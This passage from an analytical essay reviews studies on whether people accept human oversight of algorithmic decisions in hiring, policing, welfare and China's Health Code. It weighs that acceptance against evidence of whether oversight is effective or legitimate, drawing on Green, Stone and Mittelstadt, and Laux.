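The increase is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. A test that treats all 1,168 choices as independent gives about that value, but each person made four of them. If one person's choices correlate at 0.3, the p-value rises to about 0.07. Sele and Chugunova also report a regression with demographic controls that supports the result. Unlike the other group, participants who could adjust the estimates knew that they would get their chosen source only 60% of the time, which gave them less reason to choose carefully. Careless choices would push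 the share towards 50%, so this difference may have hidden part of the increase.

Letting participants intervene made the predictions slightly less accurate. The average error was 18.0 percentiles when participants could change the model's estimates and 17.4 when they could not (p = 0.04). Participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they were slightly less likely to change the ones furthest off (60%, compared with 64% for the rest). They had only the same nine facts as the model, so they had no obvious way to spot its worst mistakes.

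Participants got no feedback during the task, so they could not have noticed this loss of accuracy. When asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

The experiment measured how willing people were to use advice, which is different from accepting a decision about oneself. If there were any decision subjects, they were the American students, and nothing happened to them as a result. Being able to overrule software gives some control to the person using it, who in hiring would be the recruiter. An employer might find that recruiters adopt screening software more readily if they can change its scores, and report that human oversight had increased "acceptance". Applicants would have had no part in this and might object to the software as much as before.

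Participants also had to choose between two sources of advice and could not rely on their own judgement alone. The 66% figure therefore shows a preference for an algorithm over a stranger who was no better at the task, not that two-thirds of people would hand a decision to an algorithm if they could make it themselves.

### How to measure resistance

People subject to a decision have fewer options than people who receive advice, but they can complain, do less work or leave. Schlund and Zitek (2024) measured all three responses in experiments on monitoring, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*.

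In one experiment, 157 students at an American university joined a video call and worked in groups to think up themes for a theme park. The researchers told some students that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and others that an AI system would. The AI system was in fact a video-call account that the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message saying it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for one part of the park.

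Schlund and Zitek counted how many ideas each student produced alone. They also invited feedback on the study and recorded which students criticised the monitoring. They then repeated the experiment with 117 people.

| Measure | AI monitoring | Human monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the monitoring, original experiment | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Criticised the monitoring, repeat | 11.7% | 0% |
| Ideas per person, original experiment | 6.07 | 8.37 |
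| Ideas per person, repeat | 6.18 | 7.74 |

The original experiment favoured the human monitor, because the research assistant came into the virtual room and spoke to the students, whereas the AI sent a written message. In the repeat, both monitors appeared only as a name on the screen and sent the message in writing. Criticism of the AI fell by more than half. The remaining difference was statistically significant, but it came from just 7 critics among the 60 people with the AI monitor and none among the 57 with the human one.

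Unprompted criticism has an advantage over a rating because participants have to raise the subject themselves. But students may have felt awkward about criticising a research assistant in feedback that her colleagues would read, and they had no such reason to hold back about an "AI Technology Feed".

The lower number of ideas is harder to interpret. The researchers had told participants that the monitoring was there to make sure they produced enough ideas, so producing fewer could be a protest. It could also be a sign of stress, and one participant wrote that the AI made the situation "more stressful and less creative". Schlund and Zitek expected people to resist because they felt controlled. In the repeat, people who felt more controlled were more likely to criticise the monitoring but did not produce fewer ideas, which makes protest a less convincing explanation for the lower output.

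The researchers asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed a sample of their calls. Participants rated their intention to quit from 1 to 7. When the purpose was to evaluate their performance, the average was 5.20 with the algorithm and 4.92 with the person, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). When the purpose was to give them feedback for their development, the averages were 4.34 with the algorithm and 4.55 with the person.

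Changing the purpose of the algorithm's analysis lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, while replacing the algorithm with a person lowered it by 0.28 points when the purpose was evaluation. An employer worried about resignations might therefore gain more by changing how it uses the analysis than by putting a person in charge of it. However, the job was imaginary, and real employees who need their pay might stay and complain instead of quitting.

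All these experiments compared a human with an AI system, and none combined the two. To test oversight, the researchers could add a group in which the AI flags a lack of ideas and the research assistant decides whether to send the message. They would also need to ask participants whether they saw the monitoring as legitimate, because a student can find a monitor irritating and still think the university has the right to use one.

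### Acting out an application

Participants can also act out an encounter with a public authority. For *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026), Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues asked 43 people to use a self-service kiosk for a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a much higher-stakes one, applying for social housing. The study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden researcher simulates some or all of what a machine appears to do. Each participant used one of three arrangements for both tasks: AI deciding alone, AI deciding under human supervision, or a human deciding with advice from AI.

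The ratings showed no significant effects. In interviews, however, participants valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted to talk to someone before the decision, so that the authority would understand their circumstances, and again afterwards, to make an appeal easier.

Aljuneidi and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that standard rating questions have limits. They may be right, but the small sample alone could explain the ratings. With about 14 people per group, a comparison of two arrangements has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's fairness experiment, adding a highly involved official to an algorithm raised ratings by about 0.36 standard deviations. If human involvement had the same effect at the kiosk, the study would have had only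 about a one-in-seven chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 120 people per group.

The comparison between the two tasks was more sensitive because every participant did both, so the researchers could compare each person's answers. Even so, with 43 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference between a person's two ratings was at least about 0.44 times the standard deviation of those differences. It could easily have missed a smaller effect of the stakes. It was even less likely to show whether people care more about having a human involved when the stakes are high, since that requires comparing differences between small groups.

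The interviews are more useful for finding out what people want from a human. Participants may have rated supervision no higher than AI alone because they wanted a conversation before or after the decision, and a supervisor who checks the kiosk's decisions from a back office doesn't offer one. But the interviews cannot establish this, because people who say they want a proper conversation with an official may not rate a decision as any fairer after having one, especially if they still don't get the flat.

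### Checking survey answers against real choices

Most researchers cannot build a working system, such as a kiosk, for every question they study, so it matters whether survey choices resemble real ones. Swiss citizenship votes provided an unusually good test. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, then voted in secret.

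*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared those votes with the answers of a random sample of 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. Each respondent judged ten screens of invented applicants, described by the same kinds of features as in the leaflets. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of five designs, which showed applicants singly or in pairs, and in a paragraph or a table. One of the paired designs made respondents choose between the two applicants, while the others let them accept or reject each one.

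In the real votes, applicants' origin had the largest effect. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. This was a hard test for a survey, because respondents might not admit to such a preference and more than ten years had passed since the last vote. Yet the surveys reproduced the pattern well. The best design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, produced estimates within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

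That average includes features such as age and sex, which had almost no effect on real votes, so part of the success comes from correctly estimating effects near zero. An error of 2 points also matters more when the effect is small. It would hardly change the 28.7 points that a human decision-maker added in the hiring experiment, but it would be half of the 4 points that a 75% human share added in the British visa experiment.

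The survey's design also affected its accuracy. The referendum leaflets described applicants in short paragraphs, and voters accepted or rejected them one at a time, but the survey that copied this format was not the most accurate. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that a table makes the information easier to find and that showing applicants in pairs encourages people to compare them. A more realistic survey therefore does not always predict behaviour more accurately.

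The larger problem for research on oversight is that the Swiss respondents, like the voters, were judging other people's applications for citizenship. Neither the votes nor the survey recorded how the immigrants, who were the subjects of these decisions, felt about having their neighbours vote on them. The researchers varied the applicants but not the procedure, so their results do not show whether anyone thought the referendums were a legitimate way to grant citizenship.

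Swiss voters also received nearly the same information as the survey respondents. A rejected job applicant rarely gets a table listing the software's error rate, the recruiter's powers and the possibility of an appeal. Conjoint experiments may poorly predict how people react to a two-line email, even if they correctly predict how people choose when shown such a table. Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions have components that "don't exist in surveys".

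A German study of hiring was less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants were invited to an interview or test. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to a survey with nearly identical applicants, this time disclosing that the applicants were fictitious. The 480 employers who completed it judged eight applicants each. The table shows how two features changed the chance of an invitation, in percentage points.

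| Feature of the applicant | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish rather than German name | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Some higher education without a degree, rather than none | +2.8 (not significant) | −5.0 |

Employers may have hidden their discrimination in the survey because discrimination is illegal, but this does not explain why the survey also failed to match behaviour for education, where employers had little to hide. The match was no better among respondents who took more time, among those who scored low on a test of the tendency to give socially acceptable answers, or when the researchers compared only employers who took part in both experiments.

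Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may work better for decisions that take little time or effort. An employer who invites an applicant has to spend time on an interview, while a click in a survey commits her to nothing. The Swiss result is compatible with this, because a voter needs no more time to accept an applicant than to reject one. But two studies that differ in country, topic and method are not enough to show whether this explanation is right.

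If survey answers differ from behaviour because acting is harder or riskier than answering a question, surveys should be least reliable for the behaviour that deployers worry about most. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) notes that, in theory, intentions should predict behaviour less well when people have little control over the outcome or run a high personal risk. An employee who appeals against a rating by her company's software may face both problems, because she can't make anybody read the appeal and her manager may hold it against her.

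Forster and Neugebauer still recommend vignettes for their original purpose, measuring attitudes and judgements about what is right. Perceived legitimacy is such a judgement, so a vignette experiment can be good evidence that people think a reviewer makes a decision more proper, but weak evidence that the reviewer will reduce complaints. An employer could test the second claim directly by offering human review to a random half of rejected applicants and recording who complains and who applies again.

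### Observers, decision subjects and results

Moving from a survey to a real system usually changes who judges the decision. Langer and Landers (2021), in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, call decision subjects "second parties" and observers "third parties". A participant who imagines herself as a rejected applicant falls somewhere between the two, because she is thinking about her own interests but hasn't actually been denied a job.

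Decision subjects also know how the decision turned out for them. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, varied the outcome in a policing experiment with 642 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about either a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search suspicious men or an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a high-crime area. The officer relied on either experience or an algorithm. In the successful version, the sergeant found items that could be used to commit a crime, or crime in the area fell by 16%. In the unsuccessful version, the sergeant found nothing, or crime stayed the same.

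A successful search raised trust in the decision by more than half a standard deviation and perceived fairness by just over a quarter. The effect was about the same whether the officer had used experience or an algorithm. This is striking because the officer decided to search before anyone knew the result, so finding a crowbar could not make that decision any less biased.

The involvement of an algorithm had a less consistent effect. In the area scenario, participants trusted the inspector's own judgement much more than a decision that relied on the algorithm. In the stop-and-search scenario, they trusted the two about equally. Hobson and colleagues suggest that well-known bias in British stop and search may have made people more open to an algorithm. A police officer acted in every version of the experiment, and participants answered questions about that officer's decision. The "algorithm"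 versions were therefore closer to a human using software than to software deciding alone, although Hobson and colleagues describe the experiment as comparing decisions by humans and by algorithms.

"Success" here also means success for the police, which is a bad outcome for the man whose crowbar the sergeant found. The experiment shows that observers approve of decisions that work, but people may respond differently to good or bad news about themselves.

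The experiments in Carmen Loefflad's *Automated Decision-Making Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (2024) come closer to that question, because participants experienced the outcomes themselves. The experiments recreated social scoring, in which a system rates people's behaviour and the rating brings them benefits or disadvantages. People with good and bad outcomes had sharply different opinions of the system, and the outcome also changed why they complied with it. When participants could not see how the scoring worked, their judgements of its legitimacy depended more on whether they had done well.

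A rejected applicant who knows nothing about what the reviewer did may judge the review mainly by its result. An organisation that surveyed only the people it had accepted, perhaps because they are easier to reach, would then overestimate how legitimate applicants consider its reviewers.

Loefflad also surveyed people who use real scoring systems run by Chinese local governments. In her experiments, people who thought the procedure was just were much more likely to think the system was legitimate. Among the Chinese users this link was weak, and their views depended more on whether the system worked and whether they benefited from it. A safeguard that impresses participants in an experiment might therefore matter less to people who live with a system. However, the two groups differed in country as well as in experience. The Chinese users had also chosen to take part, so people who found the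 scoring illegitimate may have stayed away.

### Repeated use and missing groups

Study participants usually judge a system after reading about it for a minute, but a benefit claimant may deal with the same system for years. Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 200 papers from two leading computing conferences and found that most of the studies observed participants only once.

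Experience could change people's views even if the system stays the same. Suppose a reviewer overturns 5% of appealed decisions, which may sound like a useful safeguard in a description. If each appeal has an independent 5% chance of success, about 81% (0.95⁴) of claimants who appeal four times will lose every time. Many of them may conclude that the review is a sham, even though it works exactly as the agency described. Participants who read the description once would have no reason to conclude this.

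Familiarity with algorithms could also increase support for them. In the policing experiment, people who read one story about an algorithm that led to a successful decision supported police use of algorithms more than those who read about a failure. The evidence that success mattered more for the algorithm than for the officer was borderline (p = 0.053). Researchers could follow the same people over several months of using a system to find out whether such changes last and whether people come to value an overseer more or less.

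The people who answer surveys often differ from the people a system affects. Van Berkel and colleagues found that participants in the studies they reviewed came mainly from the United States. Within a country, an online panel can easily miss people who have no internet access, read the language poorly or are in prison, and these may be the people a welfare or parole system decides about. Researchers can give more weight to the older or poorer members of a panel, but a poor person who takes online surveys every week may still be more comfortable with computers than one who can't get online.

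Recruiting through the agency that runs the system would reach the right people but could bias their answers. A claimant may answer more favourably if the questionnaire comes from the office that pays her rent. An independent team could reduce this risk by collecting the answers itself and promising not to share them with the agency.

### Officials and China's Health Code

Some people may have learned from experience to prefer a system without human involvement. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines the Health Code that China used during the Covid-19 pandemic. The system, which could send people into quarantine, combined an algorithm's assessment of infection risk with intervention by officials who had some discretion.

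The researchers focused on misclassification, asking respondents about quarantine decisions when the respondents were confident they posed no risk. They compared decisions made by a big-data model alone with decisions involving officials. Respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials were involved, even after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

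Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were more likely than others to see the fully automated system as more legitimate. Household registration, or *hukou*, classes Chinese citizens as rural or urban and affects their access to public services. Members of the Communist Party were more likely to favour human involvement. The researchers suggest that disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while party members expected to benefit from officials' flexibility. This explanation is plausible and also fits the American experiment on red-light cameras and police officers, so it may also apply outside authoritarian states.

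But the choice of cases suggests another explanation, because respondents were sure that the decision was wrong. They could blame bad data if a model made the mistake alone, but if an official took part, somebody who could have noticed the mistake let it stand. In any country, an overseer who fails to correct an obvious error may make a decision seem worse than if there had been no overseer. People may also suspect an official of acting on purpose, which they are less likely to suspect of a model.

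These explanations predict different results for correct decisions. If people mainly resent officials who let mistakes stand, human involvement should do little harm when the quarantine was justified. If they expect discrimination, they may distrust the official whether or not it was justified. Researchers could test this by varying whether the person was actually at risk. They could also run the same experiment in a democracy to see how much the results depend on the political system.

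Another difficulty is that the researchers define legitimacy through behaviour, as people's willingness to express discontent with a decision. Under an authoritarian government, people may keep quiet out of fear. If complaining about an official is more dangerous than complaining about a model, human involvement could reduce complaints and appear to raise legitimacy, even if people privately think the decision is less reasonable. Human involvement could also increase complaints and appear to lower legitimacy, if people complain more because an official, unlike a model, might listen. The result about whether decisions were "reasonable" avoids some of these problems, although respondents who fear the government may be careful with that answer too.

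The finding is preliminary. The conference abstract doesn't give the number of respondents or the size of the effect. It also doesn't specify whether respondents were remembering a real misclassification or imagining one. Real memories would be rare evidence from people who had lived under the system, though respondents could misremember who made the decision. If they were imagining a misclassification, the study would have the same limits as other vignette experiments, although its respondents would know the Health Code from experience.

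## Whether accepted oversight is effective or justified

Suppose a benefits agency surveys claimants and finds that most approve of having an official review its software's decisions. This finding would not show that the official catches mistakes or that the agency is entitled to use the software. Claimants rarely know how often the official is wrong, and their approval does not settle who should have the power to refuse a benefit.

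The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. To test this, researchers have to compare decisions made under oversight with what the system would have decided alone.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court cases. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from a bad algorithm.

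A restriction on solely automated decisions can fail if humans rubber-stamp what the system recommends, as critics of the GDPR fear. The restriction also changes nothing in the many courts and child welfare offices where a human already makes the final decision. Some laws with this restriction let people ask for a human after the decision, but this puts the burden on a claimant who has already lost her benefit and may not know she can ask.

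Officials with discretion have real power, but Green reviews evidence that they often use it badly. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

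"Meaningful" involvement usually requires an overseer who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and also considers other information. But explaining an algorithm can make people trust its recommendations more even when they are wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Part of the problem is that agencies tend to adopt software because it outperforms their staff at some task, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. In their article for In-Mind, Langer, Baum and Laux imagine an AI tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80%. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of its diagnoses. She corrects half of the 10 mistakes, but she also replaces a tenth of the 90 correct diagnoses with wrong ones:

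correct diagnoses after review = 90 + (0.5 × 10) − (0.1 × 90) = 86

The doctor has made the results worse. To break even, she would have to be nine times as likely to overrule a wrong diagnosis as a correct one, even if she replaced every wrong diagnosis she overruled with the right one. Patients who hear only that she catches half of DocBot's mistakes would have good reason to approve of her review, but they would be wrong about its effect. Similarly, people in Sele and Chugunova's experiment who could change a model's estimates made slightly less accurate predictions.

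Some evidence goes against Green's argument, including a study he cites of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. Laux notes that researchers still disagree about biases of this kind. He describes experiments in which people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, but less so if they had expertise in forecasting. Green also accepts that better design could help, such as having officials make a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's. The research he reviews is a good reason to test an arrangement before relying on it, but it does not rule out that some overseers do the job well.

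### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green also argues that requiring oversight can do harm, because it reassures lawmakers and the public about systems they might otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the software. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if the scores do change sentences, the court must still address its own concerns about errors and bias.

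Oversight can also put the blame on the wrong people. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The system's suppliers blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have checked more carefully, but they had not chosen the system. Green thinks that the police leadership and the suppliers should answer for that choice.

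Green did not measure public attitudes, so he does not show how much oversight reassures people. Waldman and Martin's experiment provides some evidence, since adding an overseer raised legitimacy ratings even though the decisions were wrong 30% of the time on average. If an agency hires an overseer because of such a result, but the overseer does not reduce the errors, the higher ratings may only make it harder for critics to get the system withdrawn.

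### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental units (worth €4.30), turned it into 300 by investing it, and decided how much to repay.

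The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well at addition and who would repay. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality along with details such as age and education, while the "fair" models could not use gender or nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. They could ignore the grades. The researchers told them whether relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

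In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The AI still affected whom they chose. The estimates imply that in the group without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a similar man. This preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians.

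The table compares the average performance of the applicants whom the professionals chose with that of the applicants whom the AI recommended.

| Group | Lending, chosen (units repaid) | Lending, recommended | Hiring, chosen (correct sums) | Hiring, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

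The professionals did no better with AI than without it, and those without it did about as well as chance. Those with AI would have done better by following its recommendations. So they rejected much of its useful advice and still took on some of its bias. This comparison may overstate the quality of the advice, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a generic AI, but oversight may still have reduced it. The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. However, the model strongly favoured men and the professionals mostly ignored it, so it would probably have discriminated much more without them. The experiment also paid the professionals for picking strong performers, not for avoiding discrimination. A reviewer whose job was to look for discrimination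 might do better.

The professionals also rated the AI's fairness from 1 to 4. The average was about 2.7 in banking and 3 in hiring. Gaudeul and colleagues found no difference in ratings between the fair AI, which was designed to avoid discrimination, and the generic AI, which came with a warning about discrimination. Some professionals may have thought it fair to use gender if it helped to predict performance, although on average they said choosing applicants by gender was rarely acceptable.

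In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, recommends continuously monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions as well as training the people who make them.

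### Trust in a human who adds nothing

People affected by a decision usually know less about the human's contribution than these professionals did. Langer, Baum and Laux ask readers to compare two hospitals, one that uses DocBot alone and one where doctors review the AI's treatment plans. They report strong evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks.

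If the doctor at the second hospital approves everything, does not understand DocBot's reasoning or has no authority to overrule it, patients who expect more from her trust the hospital because of a false belief. Langer, Baum and Laux call this trust unwarranted and worry that it could help DocBot spread without making any patient safer.

Researchers could measure how much of this trust is unwarranted. They could tell one group of patients only that a doctor reviews each plan, and also tell another group how long the doctor spends on each plan and how often she changes one. If the second group trusted the hospital much less, the first group had probably assumed a more thorough review.

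In *Strange Loops* (2019), Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish actual human involvement in a decision from the appearance of it. Langer, Baum and Laux cite this legal article when discussing symbolic human involvement. Laux explains that companies have an incentive to create the appearance of involvement to avoid putting users off. Some chatbots, for example, imitate the pauses and verbal tics of human speech. Green applies the article's term "skeuomorphic humanity" to officials who rubber-stamp decisions. A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the picture of a credit card on a phone's payment screen.

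Vignette experiments can measure whether people accept oversight, but not whether that oversight is effective or justified. The reviewer in a vignette is fictional, so researchers can vary only what participants believe about her. If the description of a reviewer raises perceived legitimacy, a company could get the same increase by publishing that description without hiring a reviewer, at least until someone found out. For this reason, Laux wants organisations to disclose whether human involvement is real.

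### Purposes other than accuracy

A defender of human oversight can reply that it has purposes other than catching errors. A reviewer can treat a claimant with dignity, explain why the agency refused her benefit, listen to her objection and take responsibility for the result. Langer, Baum and Laux criticise the AI Act for concentrating on risk reduction, where the evidence for oversight is weak, and neglecting these other roles. An agency might reasonably accept slightly less accurate decisions so that reviewers can fulfil these roles.

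Green's review mostly concerns how well people judge algorithms, so it does not refute this reply. But reviewers can fail at the other purposes too, and each purpose needs its own evidence. To test whether claimants get an explanation, researchers could ask them after a human review why the agency turned them down and compare their answers with the file. To test whether claimants can contest a decision, researchers could check whether reviewers consider new evidence and have the power to act on it. Responsibility is harder to assess, because punishing a junior official for a system that her managers chose, as in Detroit, looks like accountability but protects the people who had more control.

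People's perceptions are better evidence of whether oversight respects their dignity than of whether it makes decisions accurate, because a claimant is well placed to say whether an official humiliated her. Her answer is not conclusive, however, since she may leave satisfied after an official listens politely to her objection if she does not know that the official had already decided the case.

### The right to decide

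An overseer could be accurate, polite and popular even if the system had no right to its power. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that research on automated decisions has neglected this problem. They distinguish the question of who should hold power from how people use it and for what purpose. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency mainly concern how people use power. Someone who could manage a friend's money more wisely than the friend does would still not be entitled to take it over.

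Stone and Mittelstadt focus on cases where automation gives power to someone new or changes the power that someone already has. They do not think every automated system needs a new justification. For example, an employer that screens job applicants may already have legitimate authority to choose its staff. But when courts adopted COMPAS, its developer Northpointe gained influence over whether defendants stayed in jail. Judges still made the decisions, but this human oversight did not by itself justify the company's influence.

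In a 2023 article, Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new need for justification if governments use it within institutions that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion does not matter if a new party has gained power over people. Their reply is convincing when a private supplier makes choices that a court cannot inspect. It is weaker when a company only turns an agency's published rules into software, since the agency still makes the important choices.

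They consider three possible sources of authority:

- **Consent.** People must know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Few people understand how these systems work, and a defendant cannot choose a court that does not use a risk score. Poorer people tend to have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent may work for less important decisions.
- **Public reason.** On this view, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, power is legitimate if its holders exercise it under basic principles that no reasonable person would reject. Such principles are too general to settle most details, such as how many harmless defendants a court may jail by mistake in order to prevent crimes.
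- **Democratic authorisation.** Citizens have equal influence over the decision to give someone power. Stone and Mittelstadt are most optimistic about this option because it can work even when people disagree about the details, although they say that applying it to particular systems needs more work.

Oversight contributes little to any of these. An opt-out may help with consent by giving an applicant an alternative, provided that choosing it does not hurt her chances. A reviewer who checks the software's decision afterwards does not give her that choice, and does not give citizens any influence over an agency's decision to buy the software.

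Stone and Mittelstadt cite Waldman and Martin's experiment as an example of research that focuses on what people believe. They argue that these beliefs may be especially unreliable for automated systems because people tend to stop questioning an institution once they use it every day, software can seem objective when it is not, and companies often keep its workings secret. The public has misjudged companies before, thinking well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came to light.

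### Why people's views still matter

Stone and Mittelstadt still see reasons to measure perceived legitimacy. An organisation needs public support to keep operating, so losing it can force the organisation to change. They cite campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. Perceived legitimacy also affects compliance. If claimants think a welfare system is illegitimate and stop giving it accurate information, it may work badly even if it has a sound legal and moral basis.

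Surveys can also reveal grievances that an agency's own records miss. A tenant who never appeals is not counted in the appeal statistics, but she may tell a researcher that the form was impossible to understand. Low ratings are more useful than high ones for finding such grievances because they give investigators a problem to look for, while high ratings may only mean that people do not know about the problems.

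Officials in a democracy should care what citizens think about how the state uses its power, but survey respondents have not authorised anything. They may have read two sentences about the system, heard none of the objections and had no say in what happened next. A majority may also approve of a system that mostly affects a minority. If 90% of citizens have never claimed a benefit and they all approve of automated checks on claimants, a survey will show overwhelming support even if every claimant objects.

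### Planning for overseers who fail

Green proposes replacing rules that simply require human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the city council's approval.

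This proposal addresses both inferences. The evidence would show whether oversight works, and the vote would provide some democratic authority. An elected council could still approve a bad system, particularly if few of its members understand the evidence.

Laux would build distrust of overseers into human oversight. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because their institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may fail. Elections, courts and limited terms of office, for example, protect citizens against bad officials. The two main problems Laux sees are that overseers may lack the competence to do the job or may have reasons to do it badly. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment arguably had both problems, since they chose poorly and put their employers first.

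He proposes six principles for designing oversight:

| Principle | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Justification | An agency tests whether its overseers perform well |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so they depend less on pleasing one client |
| Collective decisions | Several people review a case |
| Limited powers | No single oversight body controls everything |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal or sue when oversight fails |
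| Transparency | The public learns what overseers do and how well they do it |

These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years is harder to capture but has had less time to learn how the system works. Group decisions can improve accuracy, but they also have limits. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a case correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Two reviewers who disagree have no majority, so Laux suggests adding a third person to the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches if the check is meant to improve accuracy. Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as recruiters who share their employer's priorities will.

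Laux expects these measures to give people better reasons to trust oversight, but he has not tested them. Transparency could lower perceived legitimacy at first, if people learn that reviewers do less than they assumed. The principles also focus more on how overseers should work than on who should have power over claimants, so they do not fully address Stone and Mittelstadt's argument.

### Accepted or rejected, effective or ineffective

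Since acceptance and effectiveness can vary separately, there are four possible combinations.

| | Effective oversight | Ineffective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Patients trust a doctor who corrects DocBot's mistakes and leaves its correct diagnoses alone | Patients trust a doctor who approves whatever DocBot suggests |
| **Rejected** | Allegheny County's child welfare tool is controversial, but staff overrode many of its errors | Many people opposed facial recognition in Detroit, and police acted on a false match |

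The examples of accepted oversight are imaginary, because a real one would require both a survey and an audit of the same system. The two doctors might receive identical ratings from their patients, so to tell them apart, the hospital would have to compare the diagnoses each doctor changed or kept with what later turned out to be wrong with the patients. The hospital has little incentive to do this if nobody is complaining.

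The Allegheny example is tentative because Green's description of the tool as controversial is not a measure of public opinion. Evidence that staff often overrule the score might reassure parents who object because they think staff always follow it, but would not satisfy those who think the county should not score families at all.

More careful officers might have prevented the false arrest in Detroit. Green argues that more careful oversight would not be enough, because people would still have reason to object to police surveillance even if the system and its overseers made no mistakes. He wants a ban on police facial recognition.

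Even the hospital with the careful doctor may not be justified in using DocBot. If it is the only hospital in town and never asked patients whether they agreed to the use of AI, it cannot claim their consent, however much they trust the doctor. It would need some other authority, such as a decision by an elected health board.
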